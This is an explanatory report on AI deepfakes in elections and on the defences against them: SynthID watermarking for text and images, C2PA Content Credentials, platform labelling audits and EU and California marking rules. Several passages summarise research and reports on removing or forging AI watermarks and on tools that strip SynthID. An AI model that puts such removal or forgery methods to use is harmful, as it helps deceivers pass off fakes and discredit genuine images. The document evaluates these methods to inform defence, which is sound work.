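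Some propaganda hardly needs AI. In the Russian case from October 2026, the operators ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, to damage Ukraine's reputation. They used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, among other things. But much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Closing the ChatGPT accounts left those employees in place, although the publicity may have made it hard for the centre to keep them.

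Counts of refusals have a similar problem. In the month before the 2024 US election, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates on the two main tickets (Greene, 2025). The total doesn't show how many users made those requests, how many of them wanted propaganda rather than a funny picture, or what they later made with other tools.

Threat reports are still valuable because platforms and editors can learn from them which names to look for, and outsiders can learn how these groups work. Their main weakness as evidence is that the company chooses which cases to publish.

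### The Biden robocall

The best-known American election deepfake led to an investigation of the people behind it. On the eve of the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received automated phone calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. The calls urged them to "save your vote" for the general election instead of joining a campaign to write Biden's name on the ballot. The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) describes this as the first known large-scale use of a cloned voice to discourage Americans from voting.

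Authorities traced the recording to a street magician in New Orleans, who said he made it in 20 minutes for $1. A political consultant admitted commissioning it. By the end of 2024 he faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him in June 2025.

PolitiFact says that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The threat of a multimillion-dollar fine may have discouraged imitators, though a single case can't show that. Punishment came too late for anyone who had stayed at home because of the call. It also depends on finding a culprit within reach of the courts, so prosecution in New Hampshire is little threat to operators in Iran or Russia.

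### What AI fakes did in 2024 and 2025

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan tested the common fear that deepfakes would disrupt the 2024 elections against 78 cases that WIRED had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. For the deceptive half, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making similar content without AI and concluded that it would have been cheap. Because the collection leaves out any fake good enough to escape notice, it can't rule out a few successful ones.

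Other reviews reached similar conclusions. The Atlantic Council (2024) found shortly before the US vote that people had treated most deepfakes more like memes than evidence. According to PolitiFact, AI did not drive the spread of one of the campaign's major falsehoods, that immigrants were eating people's pets.

For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, and Indian political consultants, influencers and advertisers who make such material. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people and often made their use of AI obvious, since a hidden fake could bring legal trouble or ruin their reputation. The Taiwanese fact-checkers and officials worried less about any single fake than about floods of posts that made a view look more popular than it was. AI helped propagandists mainly by saving them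 work, particularly in translation, and helping them avoid detection. Interviews can't show how common each practice is, and creators have reasons to describe their work as honest. But if the study is right, a developer that blocks only realistic fakes of politicians will miss most of what propagandists use AI for.

American politicians also began to publish deepfakes under their own names. In the 2025 New York mayoral race, Andrew Cuomo's campaign posted a deepfake ad that attacked Zohran Mamdani with racist stereotypes, and soon deleted it, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). In Utah that year, someone circulated an AI-generated image of election results before the polls had closed.

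### The 2026 midterms

AI fakes were much more prominent in 2026, and some came from the parties themselves. Months before the video accusing Talarico of misconduct, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee had released an advertisement in which an AI version of him recited his old social media posts. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reports that the advertisement carried the words "AI-generated". Account bans are little use here, because the committee did not hide that it made the advertisement. A developer could prevent it only by refusing to generate realistic video of any politician.

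The October video was a covert attack. Researchers at Graphika and elsewhere linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had made a similar false accusation against the Democratic vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz in 2024. More than 850,000 people watched the video on its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

Even an audience of that size would probably have moved few votes. If a quarter of the viewers were Texas voters and 2% of those switched from Talarico to his opponent because of the video, 4,250 people would have changed their vote. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so the margin would change by 8,500 votes. That is roughly a tenth of a percentage point if turnout matched the state's 2022 election for governor, when about 8 million people voted. Both assumptions about the viewers are guesses, and the calculation leaves out people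 who heard the claim later from a chatbot or a friend. That group may have been fairly small, since a Pew survey cited by Bode and Groome found that only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, has the broadest count. By 26 October it had found 32 false claims about the midterms, 14 of them alleging election fraud, in 432 places across 12 platforms. X accounted for 57% of the appearances. The count doesn't show how many of the claims involved AI, and EconoTimes points out that neither NewsGuard's count nor the Brennan Center's tests measure how many voters saw a fake or changed their minds.

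The available evidence therefore gives no good reason to think that AI fakes decided a major American race, though it is too limited to rule out an effect in a very close one. Fakes could also do harm without changing votes. Pictures of stuffed ballot boxes are meant to make people distrust the result, and someone who believes them may still vote as before. Election officials list this loss of trust among their main concerns about AI, according to survey data that Bode and Groome describe. To measure it, researchers would need to follow the same voters before and after they saw the fakes.

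## SynthID and watermarks inside AI-generated content

Most of the chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests judged whether a picture was real without checking it for a hidden label, such as a watermark. The best-known watermarking system is SynthID, which Google DeepMind announced for images in August 2023 and later extended to text, audio and video. The text and image versions work in very different ways.

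### Tournament sampling in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one at random. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how to leave a trace in these draws without retraining the model. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to produce a seed, which it uses to give each candidate token several scores of 0 or 1. Anyone who has the key can recompute the scores later, but they look random to everyone else.

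The scores determine which candidate word wins a knockout tournament. Suppose a model has written "The sky this morning looked" and draws four candidates for the next word according to its usual probabilities: "grey" twice, "overcast" once and "dark" once. Four candidates make two rounds, so each word needs two scores.

| Candidate | Score for round 1 | Score for round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| grey | 0 | 1 |
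| overcast | 1 | 1 |
| dark | 1 | 0 |

In the first round, one "grey" is paired with "overcast" and the other with "dark", and "grey" loses both matches 0 to 1. In the final, "overcast" beats "dark" on the second score, so the model writes "overcast". The system breaks ties at random. The next token gets a new seed and new scores, so the system has no lasting preference for "overcast". Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Running every match would require more than a billion candidates per token, so the software can calculate the probabilities of the outcomes directly.

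With two candidates per match, the tournament leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. If "grey" has a probability of 60% and "overcast" 40%, two draws produce "grey" both times in 36% of cases and one of each in 48%. Over many seeds, each word wins half of the mixed matches, so "grey" is chosen 36 + 24 = 60% of the time, the same as without a watermark. Matches with more than two candidates give a stronger signal but reduce text quality somewhat.

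Google tested whether the watermark affected quality by sending some Gemini users' questions to a watermarked model and others to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, both well within the range expected by chance. In a separate test on a smaller model, Dathathri and colleagues found that the watermark slowed generation by 0.57%.

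### Averaging the scores

To check a text, the detector recomputes the scores of its tokens and averages them. In text written without the key, about half the scores are 1, so the average is close to 0.5. In watermarked text the average is higher, because the watermarking process favors tokens with high scores.

The watermark is much harder to detect in short text. Suppose it raises the average score to 0.52. A passage of 200 tokens with 30 scores each has 6,000 scores, and only about one unmarked passage in 1,000 would reach 0.52 by chance. A comment of 20 tokens has 600 scores, and about one unmarked comment in six would reach 0.52, so a detector that flagged such comments would be wrong too often to be useful.

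The signal is also weaker when the model has fewer plausible next words to choose from. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", which only "Mathematica" can follow. Every candidate in the tournament is then the same word, so picking a winner adds no signal. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry less of a watermark than essays do. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models' next-word choices tend to be more predictable, which also weakens the signal.

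### A paired encoder and decoder for images

Google marks an image after the generator has finished it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two neural networks that the company trains together. The encoder makes changes to the picture that are too small to see, and the decoder judges whether a picture contains the mark. During training, Google edits the pictures at random before the decoder gets them, so that the encoder learns to make marks that survive editing. In simplified form, training tries to minimise the average of

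L(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + L(g(τ(x)), unmarked), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is an image, f is the encoder, g is the decoder and τ is a random edit such as a crop. L is the penalty for a wrong answer. The condition keeps the visible difference d between the original and the marked image below a limit, ε. Raising ε would make the mark easier to detect but also more visible.

The mark can also carry a message. SynthID-O, a version Google offers to partner companies, carries a 136-bit message, enough to record which service or customer produced an image. A longer message is harder to recover from an edited picture, so Google has to balance length against robustness and invisibility.

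Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use one system for all its image generators, including future ones. Google can improve the decoder at any time, but it can't re-mark images already in circulation, so those images keep any weakness in the encoder that marked them.

Gowal and colleagues consider two main aims an attacker might have, which are removing the mark so that an AI image passes as unmarked and forging a mark on somebody else's picture. The attacker's chances depend mostly on access. Someone with a copy of the decoder can search for changes that fool it, while someone who can only submit pictures to an online checker gets much less information. Having the same picture with and without the mark also makes an attack much easier.

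Google therefore keeps the models for its own products on its servers. It also trains the encoder to make each mark depend on the picture, so that a mark copied from one image should not work on another. As a further check against forgery, a developer could store a digital fingerprint of every image it generates and accept a mark only when the image also matches a stored fingerprint. Gowal and colleagues aim to make outside attacks too expensive to carry out at scale, and don't expect perfect security.

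The reported results for everyday editing are excellent. The researchers marked 10,000 photographs with SynthID-O and applied 30 kinds of edit, including crops, rotations, filters, compression and added text. They set the detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, averaged over the harshest edits.

| Edits | SynthID-O detected | Best competing system detected |
|---|---|---|
| All types, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
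| All types, harshest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several edits combined, harshest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

Google ran this comparison itself and chose edits that ordinary people make with a phone or an app, so the percentages do not measure how well the watermark survives deliberate attempts to remove it. Some ordinary handling can also defeat the public detector. A review of detection tools by the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, found that the detector missed the watermark in a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image (EBU, 2026).

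### False alarms

A watermark detector performs a statistical test. It starts from the assumption that the image has no watermark and asks how surprising the decoder's score would be if that were true. Google's method compares the score with those of a set of images known to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked images with at least as high a score) ÷ (number of unmarked images + 1)

If 4 out of 9,999 unmarked images score at least as high as the new one, p is 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0005. A detector that reports a watermark whenever p is 0.001 or less will wrongly flag about one in 1,000 unmarked images. Google can also compare the new image's score with those of images known to be marked, and give no verdict when the two tests leave the answer unclear.

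The chance that an image with a p-value of 0.0005 is unmarked depends partly on how many of the images being checked have watermarks, so it isn't necessarily 0.05%. Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 images, 50,000 of which have a watermark, and flags any with a p-value of 0.0005 or lower. If the detector finds 90% of the watermarked images, it flags 45,000 of them, along with about 475 of the 950,000 unmarked images. About 1% of the flagged images are then unmarked.

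| | 1% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| False alarms among 950,000 unmarked images | 9,500 | 950 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | About 83% | About 98% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector wrongly flags only one unmarked image in 100, but roughly one in six of its alarms is false because unmarked images outnumber marked ones by 19 to 1. If only 1,000 of the million images had a watermark, fewer than half of the alarms would be correct even at the 0.1% rate. A platform that scans everything therefore needs a much stricter threshold than a journalist checking one picture that already looks suspicious.

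Google adds SynthID to pictures that people edit with its AI tools as well as ones they generate, so a correct detection doesn't prove that AI generated the whole picture. A photograph of a real event can carry the watermark because someone used AI to tidy up the background.

### Why a missing watermark proves little

In the same example, the detector misses 5,000 watermarked images. A bigger problem is that some of the 950,000 unmarked images may come from AI tools that add no watermark. If 100,000 of them do, AI made 15% of all the images and about 11% of those the detector doesn't flag. A negative result therefore makes it slightly less likely that AI made a picture, but doesn't prove that the picture is real.

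According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company's checker gives no definite answer about whether OpenAI's tools made an image if it finds neither a watermark nor provenance data. Images that predate the watermark would also produce this result.

Software around the detector can add errors. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found that when a user uploaded several files in one Gemini chat and asked about each, the chatbot appeared to keep repeating the result for the first. Google told the site on 16 July that it had fixed the fault. Until then, a user who asked about an AI picture first could have been told that a genuine one was also AI-generated, even though the watermark was working properly.

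### Removal and the impossibility argument

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without seriously damaging the quality of the content. The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether an altered version is as good as the original, and can make small random changes that often preserve quality and, when repeated, can turn the original into most of the other good versions.

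An attacker who makes enough changes, and undoes any that spoil the result, eventually reaches an effectively random choice from all the good versions of the content. The watermark could survive this only if most good versions contained it. In that case the detector would also find it in a lot of content the model never produced, so its results would be useless as evidence.

Both assumptions become more realistic as AI improves, since other models can judge quality and make the changes. Zhang and colleagues also removed watermarks in practice, from images and from text marked with three different schemes, with only minor loss of quality. But their proof doesn't show that removal is cheap or quick. A propagandist faking a particular politician also has to preserve that person's face and the incriminating details, not just general quality. A weaker watermark may still be worth having if most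 people never try to remove it.

### Attacks on deployed watermarks

The most direct evidence against SynthID for images comes from *MarkNull* (2026), which generated 20 images with Google's Imagen 3, applied several removal methods and asked Gemini whether the watermark was still there. SynthID withstood one method but suffered what the paper calls a "catastrophic failure" against more advanced ones. A test on 20 images can show that removal is possible, but gives only a rough idea of how often it would succeed. Even if a method worked on all 20, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. That would still be enough for most deceivers, who could check the result and try again.

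This is compatible with Google's 99.98% figure, which measures the watermark's survival after everyday edits. But it is evidence that someone who wants to remove the watermark may be able to.

An earlier claim is much less certain. Weatherbed (2026) reports in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* that in April 2026 a software developer claimed to have worked out how to weaken SynthID watermarks and insert them into other pictures, after analysing about 200 images made with Gemini. According to AI Directory, Google replied that it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks". The word "systematically" leaves open whether the tool sometimes works.

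Text watermarks also have weaknesses. *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* (Omidi, Dong and Wang) proves that simply averaging the scores has a flaw related to the number of tournament rounds, and describes an attack that needs no access to the model's inner workings. Dathathri and colleagues also tested other scoring methods, some of which detect the mark better, so the flaw may not affect every detector. Paraphrasing is a more ordinary threat, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that it weakens the watermark, though it usually changes the text a good deal.

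Forgery could let someone put an AI watermark on a genuine photograph, and a politician caught on camera could then cite the mark as proof that the picture is fake. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) reports a method that can copy a watermark from a single marked image, much more successfully than earlier methods could. It worked on several research systems and on Video Seal, a watermark that Meta has released openly. Video Seal's encoder adapts the mark to each picture, but its decoder accepts a mark largely regardless of whether it was made for that picture. Google's plan to tie each mark to its picture will therefore protect against copying only if the decoder checks that they match.

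Watermark detection can fail even when nobody is trying to defeat it. Reuters found in July that Meta's detector missed some of the company's own AI images after cropping, according to EBU. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that its watermark survives common edits but may be lost under heavy cropping.

### Who adds watermarks and who can check them

Watermarking by large companies grew quickly in 2026. OpenAI began adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT and its other products in May and to audio in July. The chip company NVIDIA, the voice company ElevenLabs and the South Korean technology company Kakao also use it, according to Mentat's *SynthID's truce*. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) reports that Google's tools alone had produced more than 100 billion images and videos by spring 2026. Meta uses its own mark, Content Seal, and TikTok's owner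 ByteDance also adds invisible marks.

Developers took longer to watermark text. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that OpenAI had a text watermark ready by about 2023 but held it back during a long internal debate. Google was marking Gemini's text by 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI followed only when European law began to require machine-readable marks in August 2026. Anthropic announced its text watermark that month, and OpenAI announced one called textGrain on 5 October. OpenAI is introducing textGrain in the European Union, and business customers elsewhere can opt in, according to Vappingo, an editing company.

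Anyone can check an image for SynthID through Gemini or OpenAI's website, but each company's checker covers only its own content. Text is harder for the public to check. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic limits its detector to eligible organisations, such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to some businesses that have to check their own output.

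Attackers can use a public detector to check whether they have removed a watermark. Restricting access to the detector prevents this, but it also prevents an accused person from checking the evidence. For images, Google accepts more risk from attackers so that a voter can check a suspicious picture immediately.

### Objections to Anthropic's text watermark

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. The company says the watermark has no practical effect on quality, adds no hidden characters and contains nothing that could identify a user. Some customers were angry anyway. In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), the journalist Mike Masnick dismisses those who are upset because they can no longer cheat, and is not very worried that the watermark will lead to worse word choices. The arithmetic of SynthID-Text's tournament sampling supports him on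 word choice, at least on average.

Masnick mainly objects that a watermark reduces every kind of AI use to a yes or no. Anthropic concedes much of this. Its detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and a translation by Claude is watermarked because Claude generates every word. If a student wrote an essay in Polish and had Claude translate it, the translation would therefore test positive, just as an essay written entirely by Claude would. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the text will usually contain too few of Claude's words for the detector to find the watermark.

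False alarms would add to the problem. If a university checked 10,000 essays written without AI at a 1% false-positive rate, the rate that Dathathri and colleagues used in their tests, it would wrongly flag about 100. Anthropic describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive", but a school that wants a quick answer may treat it as proof. A stricter threshold and a rule against punishing anyone on this evidence alone would answer much of this objection.

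Masnick also complains that Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide when the law covers only the EU. Anthropic replies that it has no durable way yet to limit the mark by region. OpenAI's narrower rollout suggests that a company can do so at least partly, although text written outside Europe can easily end up there.

His last argument is that the law addresses a threat that never really materialised, because people have recognised most deepfakes as fakes. The evidence on elections gives this some support, but he is wrong about intimate deepfakes, although a text watermark wouldn't prevent those either.

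### Careless users, determined deceivers and the people in the pictures

Watermarks work best against people who don't think about them. In July 2026, SynthID exposed a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. The watermark survived after people took screenshots of the image and shared it on several platforms. Fact-checkers normally have to look for visual errors or track down the original source, so a positive result can save them a lot of time and settle arguments that visual evidence would leave open.

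A watermark can expose a fake only if someone checks for it. Suppose 40% of political fakes come from generators that add watermarks, the watermark survives in 90% of those, and someone checks one in ten. Watermarking would then expose 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 3.6% of the fakes. If platforms checked every upload automatically, the share would rise to 36%. Gowal and colleagues designed SynthID's decoder to run fast partly because they expect it to check most of the content shared online.

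Someone determined to deceive can lower the first two numbers by removing the watermark or by using an open-weight model that doesn't add one. Removal takes less skill once somebody has packaged it as a tool, and the EBU notes that programs claiming to strip SynthID already exist.

Watermarks are easier to detect in long pieces of organised text propaganda than in short ones. The short comments that the Iranian operation STORM-2035 posted would be hard to identify one at a time. An investigator who suspected an account could combine ten of its 20-token comments and test them as one 200-token passage, if the same model had written them all and the investigator could use that model's detector. The long articles that another Iranian operation published under invented bylines would be easier to test, unless the operators had first paraphrased them with a different model.

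The subject of an intimate deepfake gets much less from a watermark, since she usually already knows the picture is fake, as the women in Minnesota did. The watermark might help her convince a school or an employer that it is fake. Police could also use the message inside an image watermark to identify the service that made the picture, and that company might have records of the user.

Even this depends on the offender using a service that adds a watermark, and many of the sexual deepfakes on 4chan appear to come from open-weight models instead.

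## Content Credentials and the labels that platforms show

Besides watermarking their images, OpenAI and Google attach Content Credentials to the files. A credential is a block of data stored with the picture, whereas a watermark is part of the picture itself. A credential can hold much more detail, such as which tool made the picture and how people edited it afterwards, but it is also much easier to lose. Several social networks have promised to read these credentials and tell viewers which pictures came from AI tools, and journalists have tested whether they do.

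### How a credential works

Six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing the Content Credentials standard in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which now oversees the standard, has hundreds of members.

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, gives the example of a photo taken with a camera that supports the standard. The camera first writes statements about the photo, called assertions, which include details of the camera and a thumbnail of the picture. An image generator would add an assertion that AI made the picture, and editing software can add one for each change.

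To tie the credential to that one photo, the camera then computes a hash, a fixed-length number that a formula produces from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common formula, has 2 to the power of 256 possible results, so changing even one pixel will in practice always give a different number.

Finally, the camera signs the assertions and the hash with a private key, a number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but making a new one requires the private key. A certificate identifies the signer. C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it trusts to issue these certificates, much as web browsers do for website certificates.

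The receiver's software recomputes the hash, tests the signature and checks the certificate against the trust list. All three checks are necessary. Suppose a forger adds a gun to a signed photo of a protester. The edit changes the photo's hash. The forger could write the new hash into the credential, but then the old signature would no longer match. The forger could sign again with a different key, but the new certificate would not come from an authority on the list. The forger's easiest option is to delete the credential before posting the photo.

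Software that supports the standard can also add to a file's history. If someone darkens the sky in a photo, the editing program records the change and signs a new credential that includes the old one. A montage can include the credentials of every picture used in it. C2PA acknowledges that this chain has a weak point. The montage doesn't usually contain the original files, so a later viewer can't recompute their hashes and has to trust the program's record that it checked them.

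### Lost credentials and misleading pictures

If someone crops a photo in a program that doesn't support the standard, the program may discard the credential or leave the old one in place with a hash that no longer matches. A mismatch shows that the file changed, but the change may have been harmless. A screenshot is a new file that copies only the visible pixels, so it doesn't include the credential. Uploading often removes the credential too, because platforms usually convert pictures and videos into smaller files and may not copy it over.

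C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the credential online. Software can then find the copy using a hidden watermark or a fingerprint calculated from the picture. This works only if the company that made the picture stored a copy and the receiver's software looks for it.

Because credentials are easy to lose, a missing one is weak evidence of deception. In its FAQ, C2PA begins its answer with "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials.

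A valid credential doesn't prove that a picture is true, either. It shows that a particular device or program signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Someone could point a credential-signing camera at a screen showing a deepfake, and the camera would correctly record that it had taken the photo. A genuine photo of an old flood keeps its valid credential when someone posts it as a picture of this week's flood, although a careful viewer might notice the date. Credentials are stronger evidence that a picture is AI-made. If a file has OpenAI's signature and an assertion that AI generated it, there is little reason to doubt the assertion.

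### Tests on social platforms

In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's video generator Sora and confirmed that it had a credential. Its reporters then uploaded the video to eight social platforms with default settings, and all eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed anything to viewers, in a note in the video's description, which people see only if they click on it. The note read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

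One video is too few to estimate any platform's success rate. Some of the eight platforms had also never promised to label AI video. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to do so, but Meta and Pinterest had promised labels only for images, and Snapchat appeared to have no connection with the standard.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, did a larger audit in the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its in-app tool, and Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

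Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explained which generators' files each platform had recognised.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Files it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All from OpenAI and Google, none from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Those from OpenAI and Meta, but not Google |
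| YouTube | About 50% | All from OpenAI, none from Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | None from Meta |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Some from Meta |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, but the percentages depend heavily on which generators Indicator chose. LinkedIn scored 67% because two of the three companies wrote marks that LinkedIn could read. It would have scored 100% with OpenAI files alone and zero with Meta files alone. The 67% is therefore a poor guide to how likely an AI picture in a LinkedIn feed is to have a label.

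That chance is probably lower. All three companies add some kind of mark to their files, and Indicator had no reason to remove it. An ordinary feed also contains screenshots, pictures that users have edited in other programs, and output from generators that add no marks.

### Generator failures and platform failures

Most of the pattern comes from companies using incompatible marks. OpenAI and Google put their AI disclosure inside a C2PA credential, while Meta used an ordinary, unsigned metadata field designed by IPTC. Of the two, LinkedIn read only credentials and Instagram seemed to read only the metadata field. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's more complex credentials.

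Meta bears much of the blame for the files that LinkedIn missed. Indicator found no sign that Meta was adding credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai site, even though the company sits on C2PA's steering committee. Instagram was at fault for missing the OpenAI files, since three competitors read OpenAI's credentials. Meta also owns Instagram, so it was responsible for failures both in adding credentials and in reading them.

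Google and Pinterest are both to blame for their mismatch, but the standard also contributed. Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA specification, which allows software to treat a file as having unknown provenance if it doesn't recognize the version used. The specification also leaves important decisions to the companies that use it, because it defines how to structure and check a credential but not how products should implement this (C2PA, 2025).

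YouTube's result is harder to explain. If each generator supplied a third of the test files, as the LinkedIn and Pinterest scores suggest, then OpenAI's files account for 33 of the roughly 50 percentage points in YouTube's score. The other 17 or so must have come from Google's files, so YouTube labelled only about half of the content made with its parent company's tools. The upload device also affected the results, so YouTube may process files from phones and computers differently.

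IPTC recommends that every generator write both kinds of mark. If all three companies had done so in March, LinkedIn and Pinterest could have labelled nearly everything in the test without changing their own systems. Generators can also improve labelling simply by adding credentials more consistently, and part of the progress between the two audits came from Google doing so. In October 2025, The Washington Post found that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a credential nor a visible logo.

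Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A missing label therefore doesn't always mean that a platform failed to read the data. Platforms that already read it could start showing labels without new detection technology.

### The rules that began on 2 August 2026

The audits tested mostly voluntary promises. On 2 August 2026, laws in the European Union and California began to require marks on AI-generated content.

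| Date | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | New AI generators must mark their output; professional users must disclose deepfakes | Generators with over 1 million monthly users must add hidden disclosures and offer a free detector |
| 30 September 2026 | No change | Generators of any size must comply |
| 2 December 2026 | Generators already on the market before August must mark their output | No change |
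| 1 January 2027 | No change | Large platforms must find, show and keep provenance data |
| 1 January 2028 | No change | New cameras and phones must add provenance data by default |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format" and detectable as AI-made. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. A separate paragraph requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. That duty doesn't cover someone who makes a fake of an acquaintance for private reasons, as the man in Minneapolis did.

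The extra time for older generators came from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline. Systems on the market before 2 August, including the popular generators of early 2026, got four more months, until 2 December, to mark their output, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but granted no other extension under Article 50, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*. Nobody has to mark older content retroactively, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, so unmarked pictures from before August can keep circulating.

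### The European code of practice

Article 50 doesn't specify which kind of mark a company must use. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed instructions, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply. It requires two layers of marking for images, audio and video, because no single technique is good enough. One layer is signed metadata, which Content Credentials can supply, and the other is a hidden watermark that can survive when the metadata is lost. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither.

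Companies that sign the code must also offer a free detector. It must be open to the public if the public might see the content, but companies can restrict text detectors to experts because these detectors are less reliable. Companies must try to preserve a marked picture's metadata when their generator receives the picture as input.

The code is much weaker on what happens after a file leaves the generator. Companies that also run a social platform or search engine "are encouraged" to preserve metadata there, and the code defines that wording as voluntary. Meta could therefore follow the code as the maker of an image generator while Instagram continued to remove other companies' credentials.

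When the code was still a draft, WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, asked for stronger rules on privacy, open-weight models and public reporting. The final version partly addresses the privacy concern by advising companies to keep private information out of the signed metadata. It requires most companies to forbid users from stripping metadata, but open-source developers only have to say in their documentation that users should leave it in place.

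By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section on marking, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs. xAI, Midjourney and Alibaba, which develops the Wan video models, are not on the list. Article 50 still applies to companies that don't sign, and they have to show regulators that their own methods are adequate.

### California's Transparency Act and SB 1000

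Unlike Article 50, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) doesn't require marks on text, but its requirements for images, audio and video are more specific. The hidden disclosure must record the company, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. Ordinary metadata alone probably wouldn't meet that standard, since a screenshot removes it.

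On 30 September, California changed the law again by enacting SB 1000, which took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the law now covers any publicly accessible generator, however few users it has. This closes a gap, since a small undressing app can do serious harm with far fewer than a million users. But operators who already ignore the law on intimate imagery are unlikely to comply with a requirement to mark their apps' pictures.

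SB 1000 also renamed the required detector a "disclosure verification tool" and allowed companies to rely on one made by a third party. The new name is more accurate because these tools look for a company's own marks and can't recognise AI content in general. Minor changes such as cropping, resizing or adjusting colour no longer count as AI alterations. The bill also dropped the requirement that generators offer users a visible label, so California will depend even more on platforms to turn hidden marks into visible labels.

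From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than 2 million monthly users must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, display it clearly and let users inspect it. They may not knowingly strip this data where keeping it is technically feasible. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's test removed the credential, so most of them probably have to change how they process uploads. These duties may still change. In August, legislators were considering a bill to rework them, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

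Violations cost $5,000 each, and every day counts separately. A platform that broke one rule for a whole year would owe about $1.8 million, which is very little for a company such as Meta. The total would be far higher if a court counted each unlabelled picture as its own violation. European fines are a bigger threat to large companies because they can reach 3% of turnover, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days*.

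### Detectors from 13 companies

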